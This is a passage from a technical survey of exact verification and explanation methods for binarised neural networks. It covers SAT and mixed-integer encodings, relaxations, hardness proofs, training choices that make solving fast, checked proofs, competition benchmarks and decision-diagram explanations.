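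Amir and colleagues choose which neuron to split on by its polarity, which they define as (u + l)/(u − l) for a neuron whose input ranges from l to u. A range from −10 to 10 has a polarity of 0, and a range from −10 to 1 has a polarity of −0.82. Splitting on a neuron with polarity near 0 tends to produce two cases of similar difficulty, which helps parallel processors share the work evenly. Their solver looks at the first five undecided neurons, starting from the input side, and splits on the one with polarity closest to 0.

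They tested this on a digit network with 90 per cent accuracy and six blocks, four of 50 neurons and two of 10, with no sign activation in the first block. With 5,000 seconds per query, the solver answered 458 of 500 robustness queries. When it instead split by halving the range of an input, it answered 218. That is what one would expect if narrowing the input range does little to tighten a sign neuron's bounds until its sign is fixed, although halving input ranges is a poor strategy for any network with 784 inputs.

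The queries may have been fairly easy. Pixels ran from 0 to 1, but half of the queries allowed changes of 1 to 15. If both ranges use the same scale, an attacker could replace the whole image in those queries.

Relaxation helped the solver surprisingly little. The solver used the trapezoids to tighten bounds before the search and a looser version that needed less computation during the search. Turning off either one slightly increased the number of queries the solver answered, although the full version completed one more proof of robustness. Amir and colleagues say they don't yet understand the differences. The result suggests that the relaxations often took more time than they saved.

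With both relaxations off, they also verified a small XNOR-Net that classifies pictures of clothing. The network mixes binary and real-valued parts, so it has no simple SAT encoding. It had two convolution blocks, with three and two filters, and an accuracy of 71 per cent. The solver answered 203 of 300 queries within two hours each. The 138 proofs took 9 seconds on average, and the 65 counterexamples took 1,318 seconds.

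### Whether binary networks are slower to verify

A loose relaxation doesn't necessarily make exact verification slow. Once the solver splits on a sign neuron, the neuron's output is constant and passes no uncertainty to the next layer, while an active ReLU neuron still passes on every variation in its input. Splitting therefore restores more precision for a sign neuron than for a ReLU neuron, although the sign neuron's relaxation is less precise before the split.

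Lazarus and Kochenderfer compared their mixed-integer method for binary networks with a leading verifier for full-precision ones. They allowed 120 seconds per query.

| Digit networks | Binary | Full precision |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 95.6% | 98.2% |
| Mean time, changes up to 0.1 | 0.223 s | 5.47 s |
| Images proved robust, changes up to 0.1 | 88.24% | 94.33% |
| Mean time, changes up to 0.3 | 0.194 s | 7.12 s |
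| Images proved robust, changes up to 0.3 | 61.78% | 80.68% |

The binary network was about 25 to 37 times faster to verify. No binary query ran out of time, and at most about 1 per cent of the other queries did. The lower share of proofs therefore reflects a less robust network and doesn't show that the verifier was imprecise.

However, the comparison probably makes binary networks look better than it should, because the two networks were not identical and the researchers converted the grey pixels to black and white. If that conversion is part of the verified network, most of the image stays constant, as in Narodytska and colleagues' tests.

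Lazarus and Kochenderfer also trained binary versions of a controller that helps aircraft avoid collisions. The full-precision controller took 41.44 seconds to verify and satisfied the property. A binary one took 2.37 seconds but violated it, and another with 8-bit inputs took 5.73 seconds and satisfied it. They describe the speed-up as about twentyfold, but it was about sevenfold between the two controllers that satisfied the property. Both binary controllers fitted the training task less well than the full-precision one.

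### Recovering what separate relaxations lose

Much of the imprecision comes from treating neurons separately even though they share inputs. Kim and Luedtke recover some of the lost information one layer at a time. They first look for neurons in the first layer whose output is the same for every permitted image. Using only what they have established about that layer, they then look for neurons with fixed outputs in the next layer, and so on.

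If this doesn't answer the query, they look for pairs of neurons that can't both take certain values. To test whether two neurons can both be off, they require one to be off and compute the lowest pre-activation the other can have. In the exclusive-or network, neuron 2 is off only if x₂ − x₁ is at least 2, in which case neuron 1 is on. The solver can therefore add "at least one of these neurons is on" to the main program as a linear inequality. Each test is much easier than the full query because it involves a single layer and no big-M constraints.

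Earlier methods for digit networks solved a separate problem for each of the nine wrong classes. Kim and Luedtke also save time by combining these into a single problem, with a variable for each class that is 1 if the solver selects that class and 0 otherwise. The lead of the selected class involves products of these variables and neuron outputs, so they replace each product with a new 0-or-1 variable to keep the problem linear. This change alone made verification 3 to 6 times faster on average, depending on the network.

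The tests covered nine digit-classification networks with two to four hidden layers of 100 to 500 neurons. Most tests limited the total change over all pixels. The table gives results for 445 queries, each limited to one hour. The LP gap is the amount by which the relaxation overestimates a wrong class's lead, as a share of the largest lead possible if the last hidden layer could output anything. It can exceed 100 per cent because the true lead is negative when the image is robust.

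| | Single program | With settled neurons | With settled neurons and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average LP gap, by network | 116–180% | 33–109% | 14–32% |
| Queries answered | 376 | 388 | 431 |
| Average time | 211.7 s | 40.6 s | 25.5 s |
| Average number of cases explored | 9,228 | 78 | 7 |

Tightening the relaxation cut the number of cases more than a thousandfold, which is strong evidence that imprecision caused most of the splitting. The proofs still cover only small changes. On the largest network, the average total change the method could prove harmless rose from 2.17 to 3.88, less than switching four pixels from black to white.

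Yang and colleagues keep track of shared inputs differently. They describe a sign neuron with input s and output f by the polynomial conditions f² = 1 and f × s ≥ 0, which, like Lazarus and Kochenderfer's constraints, allow either output at s = 0. They then introduce a new variable for the product of each relevant pair of values. The relaxation requires the matrix of these variables to be positive semidefinite, a condition that every matrix of actual products satisfies. The resulting semidefinite program is harder to solve than a linear program but retains some information about how neurons vary together.

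On its own, this relaxation can give a worse bound than the LP. Yang and colleagues therefore add conditions that are redundant for the real network but not for the relaxation. If a neuron has n non-zero weights, a weighted sum v and an output f, then n − v and f + 1 can't be negative, so their product can't be either. They prove that adding this condition and its mirror image makes the bound always at least as good as the LP bound. To keep the matrices manageable, they use many small ones, each covering only neurons that interact directly.

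They tested two networks with hidden layers of 500 neurons on 100 digits each. The table shows how many images each method proved robust.

| Zero weights | Largest pixel change, in grey levels | LP | Semidefinite | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 0.25 | 83 | 91 | 95 |
| 34% | 0.5 | 31 | 60 | 94 |
| 34% | 1 | 1 | 21 | 50 |
| 34% | 1.5 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| 19% | 0.25 | 14 | 59 | 95 |
| 19% | 0.5 | 0 | 23 | 63 |
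| 19% | 0.75 | 0 | 9 | 19 |

The semidefinite relaxation is clearly more precise than the LP, but the exact solver proved more images robust in every row. Most of these changes are smaller than one grey level, so they could not occur in an ordinary 8-bit image.

Yang and colleagues report that their semidefinite method was 4.5 times faster than the exact solver on average. For changes of one grey level, it took 11 seconds per image, compared with 252 seconds for the exact solver. But the exact solver's average includes difficult images on which the semidefinite method quickly finished without a proof. On the images that the semidefinite method did prove robust, the exact solver was faster in five of the seven rows of results.

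The semidefinite method does better when the limit is on the Euclidean length of the whole change. For the three largest limits with fewer than half the images proved, it certified 36, 13 and 27 images, while the exact solver certified 30, 6 and 23.

The semidefinite bound is also more reliable. With real-valued inputs, a solver may calculate a pre-activation of −1.95 × 10⁻¹⁴, and a rounding error could easily change its sign. Yang and colleagues therefore gave the exact solver a margin of 10⁻⁷ around each threshold. For the semidefinite bound, they can instead enclose the rounding errors, which guarantees that the bound is valid.

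### Inapplicable, imprecise or slow

Tarraf and colleagues' criticism holds for convex relaxation but not for Reluplex. A verifier that relies on separate linear relaxations gives valid proofs for binary networks, but it can miss nearly all the proofs that exist, even for changes of one grey level. Adding rules for the sign activation was enough for Reluplex to handle networks that mix binary and real-valued parts.

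Exact methods have to split more often when the relaxation is loose, yet Lazarus and Kochenderfer's small binary networks were still faster to verify than full-precision ones. Larger binary networks may well be slower to verify than their full-precision counterparts. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* notes that methods based on abstraction and propagated bounds scale to much larger real-valued networks, although such tools have repeatedly given wrong answers in verification competitions. These methods are fast because they prove most properties with few or no splits, which is much harder to do with sign activations.

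## How large a network exact logical verification can handle

An exact verifier can take exponentially long in the worst case, so the size of network it can handle depends on how far real networks are from that case. Researchers have failed to verify binary networks with 623,000 weights, yet they have verified others with more than two million in a fraction of a second, mostly because the networks were trained differently.

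### The worst case

Cheng and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying binary networks is NP-complete. A problem is NP-complete if a program can quickly check a proposed solution, and if every other problem with that property translates into it. In a 2026 preprint, Goyal and Dutta give a construction that is easy to check by hand. They ask whether any input of −1s and +1s makes a given network output +1. Running the network once is enough to check a proposed input. To show that the problem meets the second condition, they translate SAT formulas into networks.

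Each clause becomes one neuron, with a weight of −1 for any negated variable. For a clause with three literals, the neuron is

c = Sign(l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + 2)

If all three literals are false, the sum is −3 + 2 = −1 and the neuron outputs −1. If at least one is true, the sum is at least −1 + 2 = 1 and the neuron outputs +1. Another neuron then combines the m clauses:

o = Sign(c₁ + … + cₘ − (m − 1))

If every clause is true, this sum is m − (m − 1) = 1. Each false clause lowers it by 2, so one false clause is enough to make the output −1.

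For a clause with k literals, the constant is k − 1 instead of 2. Exclusive-or, for example, is the formula "(x₁ or x₂) and (¬x₁ or ¬x₂)", which becomes

- c₁ = Sign(x₁ + x₂ + 1)
- c₂ = Sign(−x₁ − x₂ + 1)
- o = Sign(c₁ + c₂ − 1)

On the input (−1, +1), all three sums are 1, so the output is +1. On (−1, −1), the sums are −1, 3 and −1, so the output is −1. This version of exclusive-or has no ties because every sum is odd.

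A formula with 4,000 clauses needs 4,000 "or" neurons and one "and" neuron, so the translation is short. A program that could quickly verify every binary network could therefore quickly solve every SAT formula. The argument is correct, apart from a misprint in the description of the "and" neuron. However, each "or" neuron is connected to only a few inputs. Goyal and Dutta's definition of a binary network allows this, but fully connected layers don't, so their proof doesn't directly cover them.

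Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete too, but this classification concerns only the hardest networks of each size, and trained networks may be much easier.

### Covering part of an image

Goyal and Dutta also study occlusion, in which an attacker covers a rectangular window of an image. If the attacker can give each covered pixel any value from 0 to 255, deciding whether some occlusion changes the prediction is again NP-complete. The proof uses an image with one pixel per variable and a window that covers the whole image. The first layer compares each pixel with 127.5, so the attacker can choose any pattern of −1s and +1s. The rest of the network is the translated formula.

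This proof has two gaps, both easy to repair. First, it assumes that the network outputs −1 for the original image. If the output is +1, the image already satisfies the formula and there is nothing left to decide. Second, Goyal and Dutta use a certificate to show that a program can check a solution quickly, but the certificate omits the position of the window and the values of the covered pixels. If these are included, a program can check the solution by running the network once.

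The problem becomes much easier if the attacker has to paint the whole window in a single colour c. For a fixed window, each first-layer pre-activation is then a linear function of the colour, mc + q, which crosses the neuron's threshold at most once. A first layer of N neurons therefore divides the possible colours into at most N + 1 intervals. Within each interval, the first-layer outputs are constant, so the network's output is too. Testing every interval at every window position solves the problem in polynomial time. This argument does not apply to ReLU networks, because their later layers can add further changes of slope.

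In Goyal and Dutta's example, an image has six pixels and the window covers four. The two first-layer sums are 2c + 2 and 2c + 3, which change sign at c = −1 and c = −1.5. With the weights they list, the network gives the original image's class for colours below −1.5 and from −1 upwards, but another class in between. (The outputs they print for the lowest interval don't match those weights.) Testing only the darkest and lightest colours would miss the error.

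The algorithm as printed can also miss errors. It tests each crossing point and one colour below the lowest, which covers every interval only if each sum rises with c. For example, a neuron that computes Sign(−c) outputs −1 for every positive colour, but the algorithm tests it only at 0 and −0.1, where it outputs +1. Adding a test colour inside each interval fixes this.

The stated running time is also wrong, because it multiplies the widths of all the layers. For ten layers of 100 neurons, that gives 10²⁰ steps per run, but a run actually needs about 90,000 multiplications. The theorem still holds with the correct count.

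For ordinary grey images, a simpler method that works for any network is to try all 256 shades at every window position. A 5 × 5 window has 576 positions in a 28 × 28 image, so this takes 147,456 runs of the network.

### Removing connections

Real networks fall between these extremes, and designers can influence where. *In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* (Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes an early attempt to do this. Its networks had four hidden layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 neurons and 623,000 weights, about three times as many weights as in the 2018 tests of the SAT encoding. The solver answered none of the queries about the ordinary versions of these networks, mostly because it ran out of memory.

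They blamed the density of binary layers, in which every first-layer neuron counts 784 literals. To remove some of these literals, they set a weight to zero during training whenever its latent weight was smaller than a cut-off of 0.03 or 0.04. The table shows the effect on accuracy and the number of non-zero weights. The last row adds a penalty on large latent weights.

| Training | Digits | Clothing | Digits on photographs |
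|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.5%, 623,000 | 82.1%, 623,000 | 74.3%, 623,000 |
| With zero weights | 96.4%, 32,000 | 84.1%, 37,000 | 78.2%, 41,000 |
| With zero weights and penalty | 96.0%, 20,000 | 83.7%, 35,000 | 78.4%, 36,000 |

About 95 per cent of the weights were unnecessary, and removing them made the network more accurate on two of the datasets. For changes of up to 20 grey levels, the solver then settled at least 95 per cent of the queries within 100 seconds each in all but one setting.

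Narodytska and colleagues also trained neurons to keep the same output under every permitted change, because an encoder can replace such neurons with constants. On average this fixed about 40 per cent of the neurons and made solving three to six times faster, but it didn't make the networks more robust. On plain digits, with changes of up to 5 grey levels, the solver found adversarial examples for 43 of 100 images, compared with 13 before.

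Counting adversarial examples also became feasible. An approximate counter finished within its limit of ten minutes per image on about 80 per cent of the vulnerable images. Baluta and colleagues had needed 24 hours for a network with about 50,000 weights and had failed on many queries.

However, a device must either store which weights are zero, using up to one extra bit per weight, or be wired to skip them.

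### Counting inside the solver

Jia and Rinard improved the solver itself. Its running count of each neuron's true and false literals lets it draw two kinds of inference without any extra variables. Take the four-input neuron that needs three matches:

- If two of its literals are false, three matches are impossible, so the output must be −1.
- If its output is +1 and one literal is false, the other three must be true.

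They compared their solver, MiniSatCS, with an unmodified SAT solver and with solvers designed for arithmetic constraints. MiniSatCS had the lowest average solving time in every test, by factors of 1.35 to about 5,100. On the two slowest networks in the comparison, where MiniSatCS averaged more than 200 seconds per query, one of the arithmetic solvers took only about 1.5 and 2.1 times as long. On a large digit network trained without adversarial examples, MiniSatCS averaged 0.66 seconds per query and the unmodified solver averaged 226 seconds.

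### Where the zeros are and how high the thresholds are

The total number of zero weights predicted solving time poorly. Jia and Rinard trained a small convolutional network on digits, once with the cut-off method and once with a method they call BinMask. BinMask gives each weight a second latent number that decides only whether the weight is zero, so training can choose the sign and the zeros separately. Both networks have two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones.

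| | Cut-off | Separate mask |
|---|---|---|
| Zero weights overall | 81% | 84% |
| Zero weights by layer | 16, 40, 84, 36% | 91, 90, 83, 92% |
| Accuracy on clean images | 97.59% | 97.35% |
| Average solving time | 756 s | 0.002 s |

The third layer holds nearly all the weights, so it largely determines the total. But a convolutional filter applies the same weights at every position, so each non-zero weight in this network's first layer appears in up to 196 constraints, while a weight in a fully connected layer appears in only one. The cut-off method had removed weights mainly where they added least to the solver's work.

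Balancing the zeros was not enough for a larger network because its thresholds were too high. Jia and Rinard write each neuron as "at most b of these literals are true". If b is 3, the fourth true literal settles the output. When literals are equally likely to be true or false, the solver has to fix about eight on average to reach that fourth one. If b is 50 and there are 100 literals, it usually has to fix nearly all of them to settle the output. Jia and Rinard therefore add a penalty to the training loss for every neuron whose b is above 5.

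The next table shows the effect on the larger network, which they trained with adversarial examples. They measured solving times on 40 images, with a limit of one hour per image.

| | Digits, no penalty | Digits, penalty | CIFAR-10, no penalty | CIFAR-10, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average b | 148.3 | 2.7 | 123.8 | 2.1 |
| Average solving time | 2,443 s | 0.005 s | 206 s | 0.009 s |
| Accuracy on clean images | 98.88% | 96.26% | 53.91% | 35.17% |
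| Accuracy under PGD | 89.23% | 87.82% | 15.32% | 24.69% |

The penalty lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by nearly 19 percentage points. Part of this drop may reflect a trade-off with robustness, since accuracy under attack rose by 9 points. But the network also became simpler. A neuron whose output depends on whether two or three literals are true is much closer to an "or" than to a majority vote over hundreds of inputs.

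### Speed and accuracy against real-valued networks

Jia and Rinard mainly compare their binary networks with real-valued networks of the same two architectures, which Xiao and colleagues had trained and verified. The larger architecture has four convolutional layers with 32, 32, 64 and 64 filters, then two layers of 512 neurons and an output layer. On CIFAR-10 it has about 62,000 hidden neurons and 2.5 million weights, most of which training sets to zero. The table gives results for the larger networks. Times are averages per image and include building the formula. The table gives ranges for real-valued networks because their verifier ran out of time on some images.

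| Dataset and largest change | Clean accuracy, binary / real | Exact robust accuracy, binary / real | Time, binary / real |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.46% / 98.95% | 91.68% / 95.6% | 0.11 s / 157 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 96.36% / 97.54% | 77.59% / 59.6–83.7% | 0.12 s / 204 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 47.35% / 61.41% | 30.49% / 41.4–51.0% | 0.18 s / 366 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.00% / 42.81% | 22.55% / 19.8–25.2% | 0.18 s / 422 s |

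Across both architectures, the binary networks were 338 to 2,441 times faster to verify, and no query about them reached the 120-second limit. Jia and Rinard describe the robust accuracy as comparable in most cases. That description fits the larger change on CIFAR-10, but for the smaller change the binary network is at least 11 points behind, and nearly 20 points behind with the smaller architecture.

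The time ratios are approximate, because the two sets of experiments presumably ran on different machines. Xiao and colleagues also tested their larger networks on only 1,000 images.

### Binarisation or training for the solver

Binarisation alone can't explain the speed-up. Jia and Rinard say that verifiers for binary networks had previously scaled worse than those for real-valued ones. On their larger digit network without the threshold penalty, MiniSatCS ran out of time on 65 per cent of images, even with an hour for each, while the real-valued verifier ran out of time on 24 per cent with only two minutes for each.

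The penalty cut that network's average solving time by a factor of nearly 500,000, and the true factor is larger because many of the slow queries never finished. The special solver mattered less once the network was easy to verify. On the penalised network, the unmodified SAT solver averaged 0.24 seconds, about 50 times slower than MiniSatCS but still far faster than the real-valued solver's average of 37 seconds.

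But Xiao and colleagues had also trained the real-valued networks to be easier to verify, by making more of their ReLU neurons stay on or stay off. Such efforts therefore seem to help more with binary networks. One reason is that the real-valued problem takes longer to set up. For the larger network and larger change on CIFAR-10, building it took 402 of the 422 seconds. It usually requires bounds on the hidden neurons for each new image, whereas a binary network's formula needs no such bounds and a verifier can reuse most of it for every image.

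One could separate the two causes by training binary and real-valued networks to the same accuracy, with and without methods that make verification easier, and verifying them all on the same machine. Jia and Rinard's results don't include that comparison. They are good evidence that one can train a binary network to be very fast to verify, but not that a binary network trained for accuracy alone will be.

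Robustness also affects verification speed. When pixels could change by up to 0.3, the solver took an average of 0.127 seconds on their larger digit network if they had trained it against changes of 0.1, and 0.004 seconds if they had trained it against changes of 0.3. A designer who needs a provably robust network therefore tends to get one that is easier to verify.

### Proofs that a separate program checks

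A solver is a complicated program, and a bug in it could make a fragile network look robust. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on that input, but when the solver reports that none exists, the user has to trust it. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) have the solver write out a proof that a separate program checks.

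A record of the earlier proof that the exclusive-or network's two hidden neurons are never both off would need only three steps: neuron 1's constraint implies that x₁ is true, neuron 2's implies that x₁ is false, and these results contradict each other.

The checker looks up the constraint named in each step, counts literals, and confirms that the conclusion follows. Because it doesn't search, it is much simpler than the solver, and Yang, Tan and colleagues verified it mathematically down to its machine code. Because their proof format includes whole neurons, one step can replace many steps about clauses.

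Some proofs soon failed the check, which exposed a bug in the solver, CryptoMiniSat-BNN. The solver sometimes reverses the literals in a neuron's constraint, and it failed to update its records when it did so. It then derived wrong conclusions about neurons. This bug would have been hard to find with ordinary testing.

Tests of the method used 960 robustness queries from Baluta and colleagues' benchmark, of which 125 had no counterexample and so needed a proof. CaDiCaL, which works on clauses, and RoundingSat, which works on linear constraints over true-or-false variables, each had 500 seconds per query.

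| Solver | Queries solved | Proofs checked |
|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL | 77 of 125 | 77 |
| RoundingSat | 123 of 125 | 67 |
| CryptoMiniSat-BNN | 125 of 125 | 124 |

With proofs turned off, CryptoMiniSat-BNN was also about twice as fast as MiniSatCS. Both solved all 960 queries, taking at most 75 and 309 seconds per query, respectively.

The same approach works for approximate counting, in which the program counts one small random group of solutions and scales up the result. The certificate lists the solutions in the group and includes a proof that there are no others. With 5,000 seconds each for counting and checking, the new method produced checked counts for 827 of the 960 queries. A version that first turned the neurons into clauses produced 41, largely because it had to record the value of every extra variable in every solution.

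A checked count is still an estimate. The settings used give at least 80 per cent confidence that it is within a factor of 1.8 of the true number, provided the random choices really are random. The certificates also start from the list of constraints, so they would not reveal a mistake in translating the trained network into those constraints.

These results also don't show that the method handles large networks. Yang, Tan and colleagues don't state the sizes of the networks in the benchmark, though Narodytska and colleagues mention one from Baluta and colleagues with about 50,000 weights. Yang, Tan and colleagues describe earlier exact methods as limited to "toy-sized" networks and leave large binarised vision and language models to future work.

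### Traffic signs in the verification competitions

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, has compared neural-network verifiers on common problems since 2020. *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023) proposed a set of binary networks that recognise traffic signs. The competition's organisers reported that no tool from the 2022 competition could handle them. According to the paper, these networks are harder than the other image benchmarks because they have large inputs, many parameters and no zero weights. Narodytska and colleagues' networks were tractable because they did have zero weights.

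The benchmark was still difficult in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists traffic-sign queries for which tools found counterexamples and others that remained unsolved. Finding a counterexample is usually much easier than proving that none exists, so these counterexamples reveal little about how large a robust network the tools could verify.

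The competition doesn't test the best logical methods for binary networks either. The thirteen tools that Ladner and colleagues list include neither MiniSatCS nor CryptoMiniSat-BNN. Most are designed for a wide range of networks, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, relies on the kind of propagated bounds that lose precision on sign activations. Running the specialised solvers on the traffic-sign networks would be informative, but they might well run out of time too, because every weight is present.

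One of the 2026 rules also suits ReLU networks better than binary ones. To allow for rounding, the organisers don't penalise a counterexample whose outputs miss the required condition by up to 0.0001. A tiny rounding error usually changes a ReLU network's output only slightly, but in a network with a real-valued first layer followed by sign activations, it can flip a neuron's output and change a class score by 2, far outside the tolerance.

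### Solved sizes and the networks in use

Jia and Rinard's largest networks have about 2.5 million weights, but in the CIFAR-10 network trained against the larger change, 98 per cent of them are zero. That leaves roughly 50,000, about as many as in the network that took Baluta and colleagues 24 hours. The number of remaining connections is a better measure of what a verifier can handle than the size of the original architecture.

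By that measure, many binary networks in current research are far too large for exact logical verification. ResNet-18, which researchers routinely binarise, has about 11 million weights and usually takes images with about 50 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10's. Even the digit network in Hirtzlin and colleagues' memory experiments has about 20 million weights, none of them zero. Bonin's largest binary transformer is similar in size.

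Small classifiers for sensors or implants are better candidates for exact verification, especially if their designers plan for it from the start. The designers would have to accept zero weights and low thresholds, which could reduce accuracy considerably on a task as hard as CIFAR-10. An engineer who receives a finished binary network with millions of dense weights can't make those design choices and will probably have to settle for finding counterexamples.

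## Whether decision diagrams, logical reasons and causal traces explain a decision

A proof that a prediction stays the same under every permitted change to the input doesn't explain why the network made that prediction. Several methods give an exact account of a binary network's decision. A program can check this account in a way that it can't check a saliency map, but the account may still be too long to read, or may answer a different question from the one the user asked.

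### The decision diagram of the exclusive-or network

A binary decision diagram represents a Boolean function as a graph of yes-or-no tests. To evaluate it, you start at the top, test one input, follow the branch for its value, and repeat until you reach a leaf that gives the output. Every path tests the inputs in the same order, and paths that would continue identically share their remaining nodes.

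To build the diagram of the exclusive-or network, we test x₁ first. If x₁ = −1, neuron 1 outputs +1 whatever x₂ is, while neuron 2 outputs +1 only if x₂ = −1. The prediction is therefore −1 if x₂ = −1 and +1 if x₂ = +1. If x₁ = +1, the two neurons swap roles and the predictions reverse. This gives three tests:

| Test | If −1 | If +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Top: x₁ | go to A | go to B |
| A: x₂ | output −1 | output +1 |
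| B: x₂ | output +1 | output −1 |

The diagram gives the same output as the network for every input, but it leaves out the hidden neurons. Every network that computes exclusive-or has the same diagram, so it cannot show which neuron passed on a change.

The diagram also shows why the prime-implicant explanation for (−1, −1) needs both inputs. Fixing only x₁ = −1 leads to A, where both outputs are still possible, and fixing only x₂ = −1 gives −1 through A but +1 through B.

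If a hidden input is again equally likely to be −1 or +1, the average output is 0 at the top of the diagram, at A and at B. Whichever input we reveal last lowers the average to −1, so each input has a Shapley value of −½.

### The diagram of one neuron

Zhang and colleagues compile each neuron's cardinality constraint, "at least k of these n literals are true", into a decision diagram that only tracks how many literals have been true and false so far. The diagram reaches the leaf +1 after k true literals and the leaf −1 after n − k + 1 false ones, so it needs k × (n − k + 1) tests. The four-input neuron that needs three matches takes 3 × 2 = 6 tests, and a neuron that needs 50 matches out of 100 takes 2,550.

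Binary weights are essential to this result. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) compiles networks with binary inputs and step activations but real-valued weights. After ten inputs, a count of matches has at most eleven possible values, but ten different real weights can produce 1,024 different partial sums. The paper's best general bound on the size of the diagram for a neuron with n inputs is on the order of 2 to the power n/2. If the weights and threshold are whole numbers, the bound drops to about n times the sum of their absolute values.

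They tested how weight precision affects a single neuron that distinguishes a handwritten 0 from a 1 in 256-pixel images. The neuron was about 97.8 per cent accurate with one decimal digit of precision in its weights and 98.6 per cent accurate with two. Its decision diagram grew exponentially as they added digits, and with five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory. Step activations make such a network a Boolean function, but its weights must have low precision to keep each neuron's diagram small.

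### Combining the neurons

Small diagrams for the neurons don't guarantee a small diagram for the network. The combined diagram tests each input only once, so it may need a separate node for every combination of the hidden neurons' running counts. With 100 inputs and two hidden neurons, there can be 51 × 51 = 2,601 combinations after the first 50 inputs. With ten hidden neurons, there are more conceivable combinations than the 2⁵⁰ possible settings of those inputs, so the diagram may be able to merge hardly any paths.

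The largest network that Zhang and colleagues compiled for all possible inputs had 36 input pixels and 25 hidden neurons, and classified only 27 per cent of digits correctly. Compiling it took three hours and used 153 million nodes. A network with 64 input pixels and ten hidden neurons exceeded the eight-hour limit. In *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) later spread the work over many processor cores, but could still compile only the four smallest networks completely.

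The program can handle larger networks by restricting the inputs to a region, such as all images within a few flipped pixels of a given one. It works out which output patterns the first block can produce from that region, builds the next block's diagram for those patterns only, and continues through the network. The largest network in the 2021 paper has 784 inputs and four internal blocks of 50 neurons each, and is 87 per cent accurate. The table shows average results for ten images. The number of flips allowed determines how many images each region covers.

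| Pixels that may flip | Images covered | Time | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 308,000 | 12 s | 5,700 |
| Up to 4 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 17 s | 494,000 |
| Up to 5 | 2.5 × 10¹² | 403 s | 5.7 million |
| Up to 6 | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 11,058 s | 16.2 million |

At six flips, one of the ten images exceeded the time limit. Layer width seems to matter more than the number of pixels. Two networks with only 100 pixels but 100 neurons in the first hidden layer ran out of memory on every image at six flips. This is probably because one flip changes a neuron's sum by the same amount whether the sum has 100 terms or 784, but a sum of 784 terms tends to lie further from its threshold, so fewer neurons can switch.

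Sparse connections can make even a complete diagram feasible. Shi and colleagues compiled a convolutional network that distinguishes 0 from 1 in 16 × 16-pixel images with 98.74 per cent accuracy. Its diagram covers all 2²⁵⁶ possible images with 5,900 nodes. They used a sentential decision diagram, a more general form that can be exponentially smaller than an ordinary one. Compilation was also easier because each neuron reads only four or nine values and there are only two classes.

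### What a program can read from a diagram

Once a diagram exists, a program can count the inputs that lead to each output in a single pass over its nodes. Zhang and colleagues keep a separate diagram for each class, so they can also find which misclassifications are possible. For one network with 784 inputs, whenever flipping at most two pixels in a particular image of a 1 caused a misclassification, the network classified the image as a 2.

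The diagrams' exact counts also provided a check on the approximate counter by Baluta and colleagues. In 2021, 89 of 115 estimates (77 per cent) fell within the promised range, slightly short of the 80 per cent guaranteed. In the 2023 tests, all 294 estimates were within 20 per cent of the exact count. The newer results don't support the complaint about the counter's accuracy, but the diagrams were still 3 to about 2,400 times as fast.

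A complete diagram can answer questions about the network as a whole. Shi and colleagues trained two networks of the same design to distinguish the digits 1 and 2, with accuracies of 98.18 and 96.93 per cent. Averaged over all 2²⁵⁶ possible images, changing the first network's decision took 11.77 flipped pixels, while changing the second's took only 3.62. On real test images, the averages were much closer, at 4.47 and 2.61. In the network that distinguishes 0 from 1, they also found a block of pixels near the middle of the image that never affects the decision.

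These facts are useful, but a program has to extract them because nobody can read a diagram with thousands of nodes. Turning the diagram into a list of rules can make it even longer. Each path to a leaf is a rule, such as "if x₁ = −1 and x₂ = +1, predict +1". Exclusive-or needs only two such rules for +1 and two for −1. But for the neuron that needs 50 matches out of 100, any 50 matches form a minimal rule for +1, so there are about 10²⁹ minimal rules. "At least 50 of these 100 match" is much shorter and equally exact. A method that extracts only a few rules from such a neuron leaves out most of the cases.

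### Short reasons

Prime-implicant explanations are shorter than a full rule list because each explains only one decision. A solver can find one without a decision diagram. The program starts with all the input values, removes one, and uses the solver to check whether the rest still guarantee the decision. If they don't, it puts the value back. It then repeats this for each of the other values. One pass is enough, because a value that was needed when more values were fixed is still needed when fewer are.

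The order in which the program tries to remove inputs determines which of several explanations it finds. For hidden neuron 1 of the exclusive-or network on the input (−1, +1), the program keeps x₂ = +1 if it tries to remove x₁ first, and x₁ = −1 if it tries to remove x₂ first.

In one image of a handwritten 0, Shi and colleagues found three white pixels that make the network predict 0 for every image containing them, whatever the other 253 pixels are. When the researchers filled in the other pixels so that the image looked like a 1, the network still classified it as a 0. A saliency map might have highlighted the same three pixels, but it couldn't have shown that they guarantee the prediction.

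No person would accept three pixels as sufficient evidence for a 0, so this explanation is useful because it exposes a flaw in the network. A short explanation therefore isn't necessarily a good sign. By contrast, a neuron that takes a majority vote over 785 inputs needs 393 matches to output +1, so each of its explanations contains 393 values. If 450 inputs match, there are more than 10⁷⁰ explanations, and the program would return just one of them.

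Zhang and colleagues demonstrate prime-implicant explanations on their 784-input network, but they let only the 28 pixels in the top row of an image of a 1 change. They found sets of top-row values that always make the network misclassify the image as a 2 or as a 5, as long as the other 756 pixels stay fixed. This is useful to know because the top row of a digit image is normally blank. But a full explanation would also have to state which of those 756 pixels matter.

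They slightly misread these explanations when they write that, because the set is minimal, changing any one of the listed pixels would change the prediction. Minimality means only that if any listed pixel is also left free, some setting of the free pixels changes the prediction. Hidden neuron 1 is again a counterexample. On (−1, +1), x₁ = −1 is a minimal reason for the output +1, but changing x₁ to +1 leaves the output at +1.

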